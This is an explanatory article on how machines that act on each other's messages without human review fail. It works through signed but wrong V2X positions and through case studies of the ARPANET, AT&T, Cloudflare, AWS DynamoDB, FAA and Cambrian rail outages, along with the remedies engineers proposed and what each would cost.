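# Hazards from autonomous systems that trust one another without human review

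## What does it mean for one machine to trust another?

One machine, whether a vehicle, a computer or a program, trusts another when it acts on a message, credential or permission from that machine without an independent check. Much modern infrastructure works this way. Routers send traffic along paths that neighbouring routers announce, cloud services open their databases to any program with a valid key, and trains brake on data from trackside equipment. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools, take instructions and facts from other agents. Few of these exchanges pass through human review, in which a person decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect.

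Attackers exploit this reliance, and a large security literature covers such attacks. The reliance also causes harm when nobody is attacking. If a sensor drifts, a message arrives late, or an engineer loads test data into a live feed, the receiving machine acts as promptly as it would on good information.

### Sender, permission and truth

A machine that acts on a message may be accepting three separate things. The first is that the message comes from a particular sender, which authentication establishes. The second is that the sender has the right to send such a message or to ask for the action in it, which authorization decides. The third is that the content is true, for example that the road is icy or that the car ahead is where its message places it. Engineers have good tools for authentication and authorization but nothing comparable for checking whether the content is true, which depends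 on the state of the world and not on anything inside the message.

The main tool for authentication is the digital signature. The sender holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Its software uses the private key and the exact text of a message to compute a third number, the signature, which it attaches to the message. The receiver runs a calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. For practical purposes, the calculation succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text, so it fails if even one digit has changed.

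The receiver still has to confirm whose public key it is using. It does this with a certificate, a small file that ties a public key to an identity or a set of permissions. A certificate authority, an organisation whose public key the receiver already stores, signs the file. Two cars can therefore check each other's messages without prior contact, because both store the same authority's public key. Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early by adding it to a published list.

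A certificate can also specify what its holder is authorized to do. In vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), the exchange of radio messages among vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users, each certificate has a permission field. According to *SECREDAS* (2023), this field limits the application information that the sender may share, so a private car's certificate need not cover traffic-light messages. In the European scheme described in *Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection* (2020), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, a car uses a long-term enrolment certificate to apply for short-term certificates, which it then uses to sign its everyday messages.

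Cloud services and AI agents more often rely on access tokens. A login server issues a program a token, which is a string of data that represents a set of permitted actions and usually expires. The program attaches the token to each request, and the receiving service checks that the token is genuine and covers the request. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a program can give its powers to another program by passing on its token, which is one form of delegation.

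### A position ten metres out

Connected cars broadcast a "basic safety message" ten times a second, with their position, speed, heading and brake status. Suppose car A is driving between tall buildings. Its receiver works out its position from satellite signals, but the buildings block some of them and reflect others, which then arrive by a longer path. The US Department of Transportation describes this problem in New York's connected-vehicle pilot, where the team added distance measurements from roadside radios to reduce the error. Car A doesn't have those measurements. It computes a position 10 metres to the left of its true position, puts it in its message and signs the message. Car B, some way behind, receives the message and checks it.

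| Check | What car B compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The text against A's public key | Passes: nobody has altered the text since A signed it |
| Certificate | The authority's signature, the expiry date and the revocation list | Passes: A is an enrolled car in good standing |
| Permission | The type of message against the permission field | Passes: cars may send basic safety messages |
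| Timestamp | The time of sending against B's clock | Passes: the message is a fraction of a second old |

When car A sends its position to car B in a signed message, B checks the signature using only the message, the signature and A's public key. The check doesn't use A's true position, so it passes whether the error in the reported position is zero, 10 metres or 10 kilometres, as long as A signed the message after the error was introduced. *SECREDAS* describes an attack in which someone falsifies the data on its way to the car's radio unit, which then puts a valid signature on the false values.

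Car A need not be substandard either. *Tracking vehicles equipped with DSRC* reports that the US safety standard requires 68% of broadcast positions to fall within 1.5 metres of the true position. A 10-metre error would almost never occur if errors scattered around the true position in a bell curve of that width, but reflected signals push the position to one side. The same paper calls this hidden bias difficult to estimate and filter out. A car could therefore meet the 68% figure over a day's driving and still be 10 metres off for the length of a block.

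Lanes are 3 to 4 metres wide, so the error makes car A appear about three lanes from its real position. Car B may brake for a car that isn't there or treat A's real lane as empty.

Plausibility checks might help by testing received data against physical limits, earlier data or the receiver's own observations. ETSI's proposals include tests for a sender outside the acceptable range, a position off the map's roads and a vehicle that appears suddenly. A steady shift of 10 metres on a wide avenue could get through all of these, since A's reported track stays smooth and on the road. B's radar or camera could contradict the message if it had a view of A, but V2X is most useful where it has none. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) notes that the standard calls a message with a proper signature and a flawed payload "spurious", and describes the standard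 as unclear about what counts as a valid plausibility check.

Revocation is even slower. According to ETSI, the first European certificate policy only required authorities to stop issuing new certificates to a misbehaving station, and it let stations load certificates up to three months in advance. Under that policy, a car with a faulty receiver could keep sending incorrect messages with valid signatures for weeks.

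Signatures are still useful, though. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) stress-tested a message protocol for aircraft with forged messages, at a density of 50 aircraft per square kilometre. The system rejected 166,744 invalid messages and accepted none with authentication on, but accepted 163,874 with it off. The tests covered forgery, replay, reordering, duplication and mixtures of these, all of which concern a message's origin or timing. The results therefore don't show what happens when a legitimate aircraft mistakenly reports the wrong position.

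### Silent, late, wrong and contradictory

A sender can also fail by falling silent or by sending its message late. Or it may send different values to different receivers, such as a signal to one car that it is braking and to another that it is accelerating. Engineers call it a Byzantine fault when a component sends wrong or conflicting information instead of falling silent.

Missing or late messages are easier to detect than wrong or conflicting ones. If a message is due every 100 milliseconds, a timer exposes a gap and a timestamp exposes a delay, but neither reveals a wrong value. Conflicting values are even harder for a single receiver to detect, because each copy looks normal on its own and the contradiction appears only when receivers compare what they received, as in voting schemes. In *Intent-First Aerial V2V*, a lost message only removes information, while an accepted wrong one can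 create a false clearance to proceed. According to *LAST-V2X* (2026), all these faults involve a mismatch between the physical world and the information available to the vehicle.

Any of them can happen by accident or by design. The car industry's term for false content in V2X messages is "misbehaviour". *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from the connected-vehicle association 5GAA, defines it as the "wilful or inadvertent transmission of incorrect data". The paper lists innocent causes, such as satellite positioning that fails in a tunnel and cameras that miss objects in poor light, and adds that the net effect is the same whatever the cause.

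That holds for one message and one receiver, but accidents and attacks differ over many messages. An attacker can choose errors just small enough to pass the checks, while a faulty sensor produces such errors only by chance. Accidents can also affect many machines at once, as when every car on a street loses the signal from the same satellites. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason, and it makes agreement among many machines weaker evidence that they are right.

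An accident can also happen without a broken part. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief on unintended failures of artificial intelligence, describes a fictional engineer at a regional grid operator who, while debugging, lets simulated data into a public feed. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity. A utility's software reads the feed, concludes that generation is unprofitable and shuts down several large plants. The grid operator corrects the mistake within a few seconds, but by then the region has no power. The story isolates the mechanism well because the feed is authentic and the software is authorized to read it and to command the plants, but the content is false.

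### Why nobody looks

The obvious remedy is to have a person check before the machine acts. Designers leave that person out because human review is slow and expensive, and there is too much to review. All three problems are severe on the road.

Car B has about 100 milliseconds before A's next message arrives. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, argues that alerting a human operator is not a viable response on that timescale. Human reaction times support this claim, since people take roughly a second to react to something they expect and longer to judge something they don't. The purpose of automated emergency braking is also to react faster than a human driver.

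The volume of messages also makes human review impractical. With 50 connected cars in range, B receives 500 messages a second. If each message took five seconds to review, B alone would need 2,500 reviewers working at once.

Even the automatic checks take up much of the available processing time. Conventional verification takes about 2 milliseconds per signature, according to *SALT-V* (2025), so a processor that handled signatures one at a time would spend the whole second on those 500 messages. *SALT-V* proposes using full signatures on only a tenth of the traffic and a method that needs less computation on the rest. Checking whether a message is true is slower than checking who sent it, and has to compete for the same limited time.

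Cloud services and AI agents often have more time for human review than a braking car does. The main reasons they run without it are the volume of decisions and the cost of reviewing them. A company that automates a task to save labour gains little if an employee must approve every step.

### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

Researchers who study accidents have long disagreed about whether anyone can run such systems safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow started the dispute with his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains his theory, which is based on two properties of systems. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not foresee, through shared components, feedback loops and indirect readings. It is tightly coupled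 if it has no slack, meaning that its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and few substitutes are available.

A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and the reverse is also true. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent lecturer and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both, and Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine in a way that baffles the operators and spreads before they understand it. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and staff could have handled any of the four alone. Perrow called this a system accident, and described it as "normal" because it is built into the system, even if it rarely happens.

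System accidents are rare. The same entry classes the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters as avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers rather than system accidents.

Researchers who studied organisations with dangerous work and good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, replied with what became known as high-reliability theory. They attribute those records to expertise, stable procedures, a real priority on safety, constant attention to small problems, and backups for equipment and people. These organisations also give authority to front-line workers, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

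*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both schools. Perrow classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but his classification predicts accidents poorly. Commercial aviation is very safe even though he placed it among the high-risk industries, while mining is less safe even though he placed it among the low-risk ones. The high-reliability researchers had chosen systems that engineers had already made less tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft well apart and divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers, so controllers have time to correct mistakes.

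Both sides also assume that accidents start with something breaking, and Leveson and colleagues offer the Mars Polar Lander as a counterexample. During the descent, the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded and produced a stray signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The lander crashed even though every component was working correctly.

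When machines act on one another's messages, how tightly they are coupled matters more than whether accidents are inevitable. Human review provides slack, and without it, what happens in one machine happens almost at once in the next. High-reliability theory is hard to apply here because it relies on front-line people who notice that something is off and have time to intervene. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a "culture of reliability" among operators may not be enough for autonomous weapons that run almost entirely apart from them. The same doubt applies to cars that brake in response to one another's messages.

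Organisations still decide how machines are coupled, and air traffic control is evidence that they can choose to leave room for error. But buying better parts will not prevent this kind of failure, because the two cars, like the lander, could fail with nothing broken. Car A's receiver applied its normal method to the signals that reached it, its radio signed what it was given, and car B braked as its programmers intended.

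## How can one faulty message disable a whole network?

Car A's wrong position reaches only the cars in radio range, and a new message replaces it a tenth of a second later. A fault spreads much further when machines pass on what they receive, or when receiving a message makes them send new ones. That happened on a research network in 1980, on AT&T's telephone network in 1990 and at the internet company Cloudflare in 2025. None of the three was under attack, and engineers published detailed accounts of each failure.

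### ARPANET, 27 October 1980

The ARPANET was the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. Its nodes were minicomputers that passed data from one to the next across the country. On 27 October 1980 the network became unusable for several hours. The standard account is *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981) by Rosen, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that operated the network.

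To choose good routes, each node needed current information about every connection in the network. Each node issued between one and twelve routing updates a minute, listing its working lines and the average delay on each. Updates spread by flooding, in which a node sent each new update it received to all its neighbours, including the one that had supplied it. The supplier treated the returning copy as a receipt, and sent the update again if no receipt arrived within about 100 milliseconds. An update usually reached the whole network in about 100 milliseconds.

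Flooding stops only if nodes can recognise an old update. Each update therefore carried a six-bit sequence number, from 0 to 63, after which the count returned to 0. A node compared this number with that of the last update it had accepted from the same originator. It forwarded the new one if it was later and discarded it otherwise. Because the count wraps round, "later" cannot simply mean "larger", since 2 should come after 62. The rule was that number *n* is later than number *m* if either of these holds:

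- *n* > *m*, and *n* − *m* is at most 32
- *n* < *m*, and *m* − *n* is more than 32

On a clock face with 64 positions, *n* counts as later than *m* if it is no more than half a turn ahead. At twelve updates a minute, half a turn takes over two minutes, so two numbers that far apart should never have been in circulation together.

That day two neighbouring nodes, 29 and 50, had hardware faults. Node 29 was dropping bits, turning ones in its memory into zeros. When staff examined the memory of several nodes, they found it full of updates from node 50, which was no longer on the network. The updates were identical except for their sequence numbers, which repeated the pattern 8, 40, 44 down the queue.

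| Sequence number | In binary | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 | |
| 40 | 101000 | The bit worth 4 is missing |
| 8 | 001000 | The bit worth 32 is missing |

Rosen inferred that node 50 had issued one update, number 44, and that a faulty node had retransmitted it at least twice with bits dropped. The team first suspected that node 50's clock was running far too fast, but dropped bits explain why the three copies were otherwise the same. Rosen acknowledges that the original could have been number 8, with bits added, but dropped bits were the more common fault.

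Under the rule, each copy was later than one of the others:

- 44 is later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4, which is at most 32.
- 40 is later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32, which is also at most 32.
- 8 is later than 44, because 8 is the smaller number and 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

A node that held 8 accepted 40, then 44, then 8 again, and forwarded each one to all its neighbours. Because routing had high priority, this work took processor time and memory that other tasks needed. Neighbouring nodes also tested the line between them by exchanging short greetings. Nodes with no free memory to receive the greetings declared working lines dead.

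The operators fixed this by replacing "at most 32" with "less than 32" in the first condition. The gap between 40 and 8 is exactly 32, so 40 no longer counts as later than 8. A node that holds 8 now rejects both 40 and 44, which breaks the cycle. Rosen warned that related problems could still occur, and one is easy to construct. Copies numbered 0, 21 and 42 would still replace one another in a cycle under the new rule, because the gaps are 21, 21 and 42. However, dropped bits alone could not turn 42 into 21, so a different fault would have to produce these copies.

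To protect updates from corruption, a sending node attached a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, and the receiver recomputed it to detect any change in transit. But when a node had to resend a packet, it built a new one from contents stored in a table. If a bit had already dropped in the table, the node computed a correct checksum for the wrong number, much as car A put a valid signature on a wrong position. The hardware had its own check for dropped bits, but the operators had turned it off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until somebody went to restart it.

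Staff tried restarting the nodes in their own building. These worked well until they rejoined the network and their neighbours sent them the same bad updates. Restarting every node at once would have cleared the fault immediately, because no node would have had a copy to pass on, but there was no quick way to do it. Within an hour the staff had a workable plan to patch every node to ignore updates from node 50. Distributing the patch took several hours more because the nodes were mostly unattended and the control centre could reach them only through the network that had failed.

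### AT&T, 15 January 1990

Every message that spread the failure of AT&T's long-distance network was correct. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official report. The network ran on 114 computerised switches. At about 2:30 in the afternoon, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and started a recovery routine that took four to six seconds. It sent its neighbours a request to hold new calls, and they marked it as out of service. A few seconds later it was working again and sent out calls.

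Under AT&T's older software, a returning switch sent a message that it was back, and its neighbour double-checked. AT&T later dropped this exchange to save time. Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, described the change in a trade magazine article quoted in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). With the new software, a neighbour treated the first call from a returning switch as the sign that it was back and began updating its records. A programming flaw left the neighbour's signalling processor vulnerable for several seconds during this update, and if two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other in that time, they damaged data in its memory.

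*All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper (Burke, 1995), reconstructs the flaw as a misplaced "break" instruction in a C program. When the second call arrived too soon, the program should have left an inner test and gone on to process the message. Instead, it left the whole block of code and skipped the step that set up pointers to the message's data, and the next step overwrote something else.

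The damaged processor shut down to restart, and a backup took over. The backup ran the same program, so another pair of closely spaced calls disabled it in the same way, and the switch dropped off the signalling network. According to Seese, the shutdown was meant to stop a problem from spreading. But a switch that shut down also notified its neighbours, recovered and sent them calls. This exposed them to what had just disabled it, so the protective routine spread the failure from switch to switch.

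The trouble lasted until 11:30 that night. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reports that 83 million of the 148 million calls dialled that day got through. Traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday. Engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, which reduced the message load on the affected processors, and restored the previous program the next day.

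The receiving switches treated traffic from a neighbour as proof that the neighbour was healthy. They were right about the New York switch, which had recovered. But their software worked only if a returning switch left a short gap between its first calls, and that was not a safe assumption.

AT&T had a similar failure on its data network eight years later. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that while crews were upgrading the software on one switch, it sent a wave of false messages to the other 145 switches and overloaded them.

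### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. One Cloudflare product scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a file that lists its "features", the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. A database query generates a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare used to send each version to its entire network at once.

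In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Before the change, it had access to only one database. Afterward, it also had access to the underlying copy of the table in a second database, so it returned duplicate rows and the file grew.

The software on the servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says in its post-mortem that the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, but also that it contained more than 200, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The program checked the count, got an error, had no instructions for handling it and crashed. Visitors to websites across the network saw error pages. An older version of the software kept running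 but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked human visitors.

Diagnosis was slow because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files, so the servers could receive either a good file or a bad one every five minutes. The company's status page, which ran on third-party equipment, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic.

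As on the ARPANET, the failure also blocked some of the ways to repair it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's recovery plan, acknowledges that its own security systems kept staff from using tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down.

The servers accepted the file because it came from inside the company. Cloudflare checked what customers sent, but said in a later review that its own code had been written on the assumption that inputs would always be valid. The file was exactly what the query had produced, with no memory fault or transmission error.

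### What would have stopped them, and at what cost?

Engineers proposed or adopted four main remedies after these failures. None of them would have stopped all three.

| Remedy | ARPANET | AT&T | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating internal data | Yes, with a check on timing | No | Yes, with a safe response to bad data |
| Checksums on stored data | Probably | No | No |
| Limits on each sender | Would have contained it | Probably | No |
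| Staged release | No | In part | Yes |

After the outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input. A stricter check alone would have achieved little, because the software had already detected that the file was too big but had no safe way to proceed. Under the procedures that Cloudflare announced in 2026, a server rejects a file it cannot read and keeps using the previous one. If it has no previous file, it lets traffic through with reduced protection. The drawbacks are that some bots get in and that old data can also do damage, as it did in the failure of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025.

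On the ARPANET, 8, 40 and 44 were all legal sequence numbers, so a range check would have passed them. A timing check would have caught the fault. Going from 8 to 40 takes 32 updates, and going from 44 round to 8 takes 28. At twelve updates a minute, either needs at least two minutes, yet the copies arrived almost together. However, the check would have added processing to every update and risked rejecting genuine updates from a node that had just restarted its count. At AT&T there was nothing to reject, because the calls were valid. The old double-check of a returning switch might have helped, but AT&T had removed it to save time.

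Rosen considered checksums on stored data but decided against them. For the check to be fully reliable, a node would have had to recompute the checksum every time it read the table, which needed a lot of either processor time or memory. Both were scarce, and this was the first such problem in a year and a half. He preferred new hardware that would correct single-bit errors automatically, a feature now standard in servers. A checksum would not have helped at Cloudflare, because it would have matched the bad file. AT&T's software did detect its damaged data, but it responded by shutting down, which spread the failure.

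Rosen thought the main lesson was about resources. In his view, the routing program had worked correctly, but a high-priority task had used so much of each machine's capacity that nothing else could run. The designers had limited how many updates a node could generate, but not how many copies other nodes could forward. If each receiver had also refused to process more than a dozen updates a minute from any one originating node, the three copies would have used very little of its time. Rosen wanted an alarm that would take a node out of service when one task used too much of its capacity. Such an alarm has to be very reliable, because a false one disables a healthy machine. The AT&T failure shows that this risk is especially serious when every machine has the same fault.

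A limit on how fast a returning switch could send calls would probably have protected AT&T's network, though it would have briefly delayed some callers. Seese said that messages received further apart would not have triggered the problem. But limits can also cause failures. Cloudflare's software crashed when it reached a cap of 200 features, which was meant to stop one module from using too much memory.

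Staged release means sending a change to a few machines first, watching them, and extending it only if they stay healthy. Cloudflare already did this with new software but not with configuration files, which it sent to most of its servers within seconds so it could respond quickly to new attacks. That speed contributed to another outage on 5 December 2025, when staff turned off an internal testing tool through a settings system that, according to Cloudflare, did not roll out changes gradually. The change exposed another bug and disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

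Cloudflare has since extended staged release to configuration, and says that a repeat of the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system withdrew it. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the bad file crashed the newer software as soon as it loaded. Staged release makes protection slower, and a file that changes every five minutes leaves little time to watch each stage. The safety programme also introduced risks. Cloudflare (2026) attributes an outage on 20 February 2026 to one of the programme's changes, which was meant to automate a task that staff had been doing by hand.

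Staged release would have helped AT&T less. The new program ran on all 114 switches for about a month, including the Christmas period, before anything triggered its flaw, so a trial of a few days would almost certainly have found nothing. Leaving half the switches on the old program for months would have limited the damage, since those switches could not have failed in this way, but AT&T would have had to maintain two versions and make sure they worked together. The ARPANET failure did not follow a release, so staging would not have prevented it.

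Faster recovery needs a separate route to the machines. Cloudflare has built backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Such emergency access is also a security risk because it gives more people a way around the normal controls.

### The outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 a flood of messages again disabled a large network, this time at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through the installation of a new router on a fibre-optic line that had an undetected flaw (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The installation set off a cascade of messages on a backup copper line, and radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.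 The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the agency counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilized once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked El Dorado and a second site in Texas, much as the ARPANET had recovered once its nodes ignored node 50. It is less clear that the underlying faults were similar. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. None of them has publicly explained why equipment elsewhere was so easily overwhelmed.

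In the week of the ground stop, 11 to 17 November, Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency also had outages, and many people suspected a common cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a latent defect in a network fix, JPMorgan a software bug and Apple an internal update.

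Those statements don't prove that the outages were independent, and most of the organisations have released few details. But seven failures in seven days are weak evidence of a link, because large organisations often have outages and people notice the ones that fall close together. To show that one failure caused another, investigators would need to find a message, a faulty update or a shared component that connected them, as Rosen's colleagues did when they found node 50's updates in the memory of other machines. The closest thing to a common factor so far is the rush to fix newly discovered security flaws. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed such patching for the NSA's outage, but he was speaking only about the NSA.

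## What happens when a machine acts on stale or missing information?

A Cloudflare server that cannot read a new configuration file now keeps using the previous one, because old information usually does less harm than none. That works only if something limits how old the information can get, and if the receiver can tell a lost message from one that nobody needed to send. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outdated plan cut off a major database at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, for nearly three hours and disrupted other services for more than 14 hours. In October 2017, trains in Wales ran without seven speed restrictions because a signalling computer had restarted without them.

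### The old plan and the clean-up

The database, DynamoDB, stores data for AWS's customers and for many of AWS's own services. To connect to it, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DNS returns the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers.

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two software components that keep their DNS records up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

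Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the last one applied. It checks only once, then updates each of DynamoDB's names in turn. In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that an Enactor also needs a lock on each name, so that only one Enactor updates the name at a time. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. That night, one Enactor failed several times in a row. In Howard's example, which uses made-up numbers, it was still trying to apply plan 110 when the others had reached plan 145.

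| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 11:48 pm | Enactor 1 checks that its plan is newer than the live one, then falls behind. The Planner issues many newer plans. |
| | Enactor 2 applies a much newer plan to every name and starts a clean-up of old plans. |
| | Enactor 1 gets the lock and writes its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main name in the region. |
| 11:48 pm | Enactor 2's clean-up deletes the old plan, which is now live. The name has no addresses left. |
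| 12:38 am | Engineers identify DNS as the source of the outage. |
| 2:25 am | They restore the addresses. The system that manages physical servers starts to renew its expired leases. |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of that system. |
| 5:28 am | All the leases are back. A backlog of network settings begins to go out to new virtual servers. |
| 5:30 am | Customers start to see connection errors as health checks remove working equipment. |
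| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off automatic removal. |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed again. |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers turn automatic removal back on. |

Enactor 1's check was correct when it ran, but the result was out of date by the time the Enactor used it. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, calls this a classic "time-of-check to time-of-update" flaw.

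The old plan would probably have done little harm by itself. Howard said the designers had allowed for an older plan going live, since the next update would replace it. They had not expected one so old that the clean-up would delete it. AWS's response also suggests that old plans are tolerable. By 5:38 am engineers had turned off the DNS automation in every region, and it stayed off for at least four days while they tested a fix. DynamoDB kept running, although adding capacity was harder.

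The next update should have repaired even the deletion, but it failed, as did every update after it. Each update saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing so that operators could go back to it, and the code could not handle the live plan being missing. Operators had to repair the directory by hand. As at Cloudflare, the failure also disabled some of the repair tools, many of which relied on a working Enactor.

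Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post on Howard's talk, points out that five mechanisms meant to improve reliability combined to cause this failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. The failure would have been hard to find in advance, because Howard said a test could run a million times without producing the timing that triggered it. After the outage, the team built a mathematical model of the system and found the original design was sound. Small changes over the years had introduced the flaw, so a model made at the design stage would have missed it.

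### Expired leases and healthy machines

During the outage, a lookup of DynamoDB's name returned a successful reply that contained no addresses, according to Kazuya's transcript. DNS gives the same reply when a name has never had an address of the requested type, so a program could not tell from the reply that anything was wrong.

One of the systems that needed DynamoDB manages the physical servers that host AWS customers' virtual servers. It holds a lease on each physical server, a claim that expires unless renewed. Every few minutes it uses DynamoDB to check the server's state and renews the lease. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the region gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

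When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the manager had a huge number of leases to renew at once. According to AWS, the attempts took so long that they timed out before they finished, and the manager then queued more. AWS hasn't published the figures, but a made-up example shows how this can stop a recovery. Suppose the manager can process 50 attempts a second, each attempt times out after 60 seconds, and 10,000 leases need renewing. The first 3,000 succeed. The other 7,000 time out, and the manager adds 7,000 new attempts to the back of the queue. If it still has to process the 7,000 expired attempts first, that takes 140 seconds, and by then the new ones have timed out too. From then on, every attempt expires before the manager reaches it.

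Waiting longer would not have helped, because each failed attempt created another. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

New virtual servers could then start, but the system that sends them their network settings had its own backlog, so many started without a working connection. AWS's load-balancing service brought these servers into use and ran health checks on them. Some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy, because the settings had not yet arrived. The service removed the equipment, then restored it when the next check succeeded. The repeated switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered the automatic removal of load-balancing capacity in entire zones. This left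 some applications with too little capacity for their traffic. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off automatic removal and all the healthy equipment came back into service.

### A support site that was ready for silence

From 11:48 pm to 2:40 am, AWS customers could not create, view or update support cases. The support site had switched to another region, as its designers intended. It relied on a separate subsystem for information about customers' accounts, and the designers had set it to proceed without that information if a request failed. But that night the subsystem responded with invalid data, which led the site to block legitimate customers.

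The designers had protected the site against missing answers but not against wrong ones, which it can detect only if it has other evidence about the right answer. To handle missing answers, they only had to decide what the site should do without one.

The site could have found some evidence of a fault in the pattern of answers. If the subsystem normally rejects a few customers in a thousand and suddenly rejects nearly all of them, a fault is much more likely than a wave of ineligible customers. But overriding a refusal is riskier than proceeding without an answer, because some refusals are correct. A site that ignored refusals whenever they became common would also let in people whose accounts AWS had closed for good reason. AWS says it took further action at 2:58 am to prevent a recurrence, but doesn't say what it did.

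### The Cambrian lines, 20 October 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. A computer at Machynlleth called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. The driver sees the speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force near level crossings to give people crossing enough warning of a train. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how all seven disappeared.

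Just after 11 pm on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that it had already released to another train. The radio block centre restarted, as it was programmed to do after such conflicts and did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed limits because, unlike the permanent ones, they were stored in memory that is cleared by a restart. A separate server held a copy and should have sent them again.

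That server's program ran as several threads, or parts that work side by side. One exchanged messages with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, which passed the restriction data between them, had stopped. Engineers reproduced the failure in a laboratory by stopping the same thread. A corrupted database entry probably caused the thread to stop, but RAIB could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database while restoring service.

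The other two threads kept sending messages every half-second to confirm that their links worked. The links had alarms to detect when these messages stopped, but nothing monitored the third thread.

| Part of the system | What reached it after the restart | How it treated this |
|---|---|---|
| Radio block centre | No restriction data | No restrictions were in force |
| Trains | Maximum speeds without the restrictions | These were the correct speeds |
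| Signallers' terminal | No change to earlier data | All seven restrictions were still in force |
| Link alarms | A message every half-second | The server was communicating normally |

The trains handled the missing data as an absence of restrictions. The terminal handled it as an absence of changes, because its software was written to receive restriction data only when something changed. It therefore could not distinguish a stopped thread from a night with no changes.

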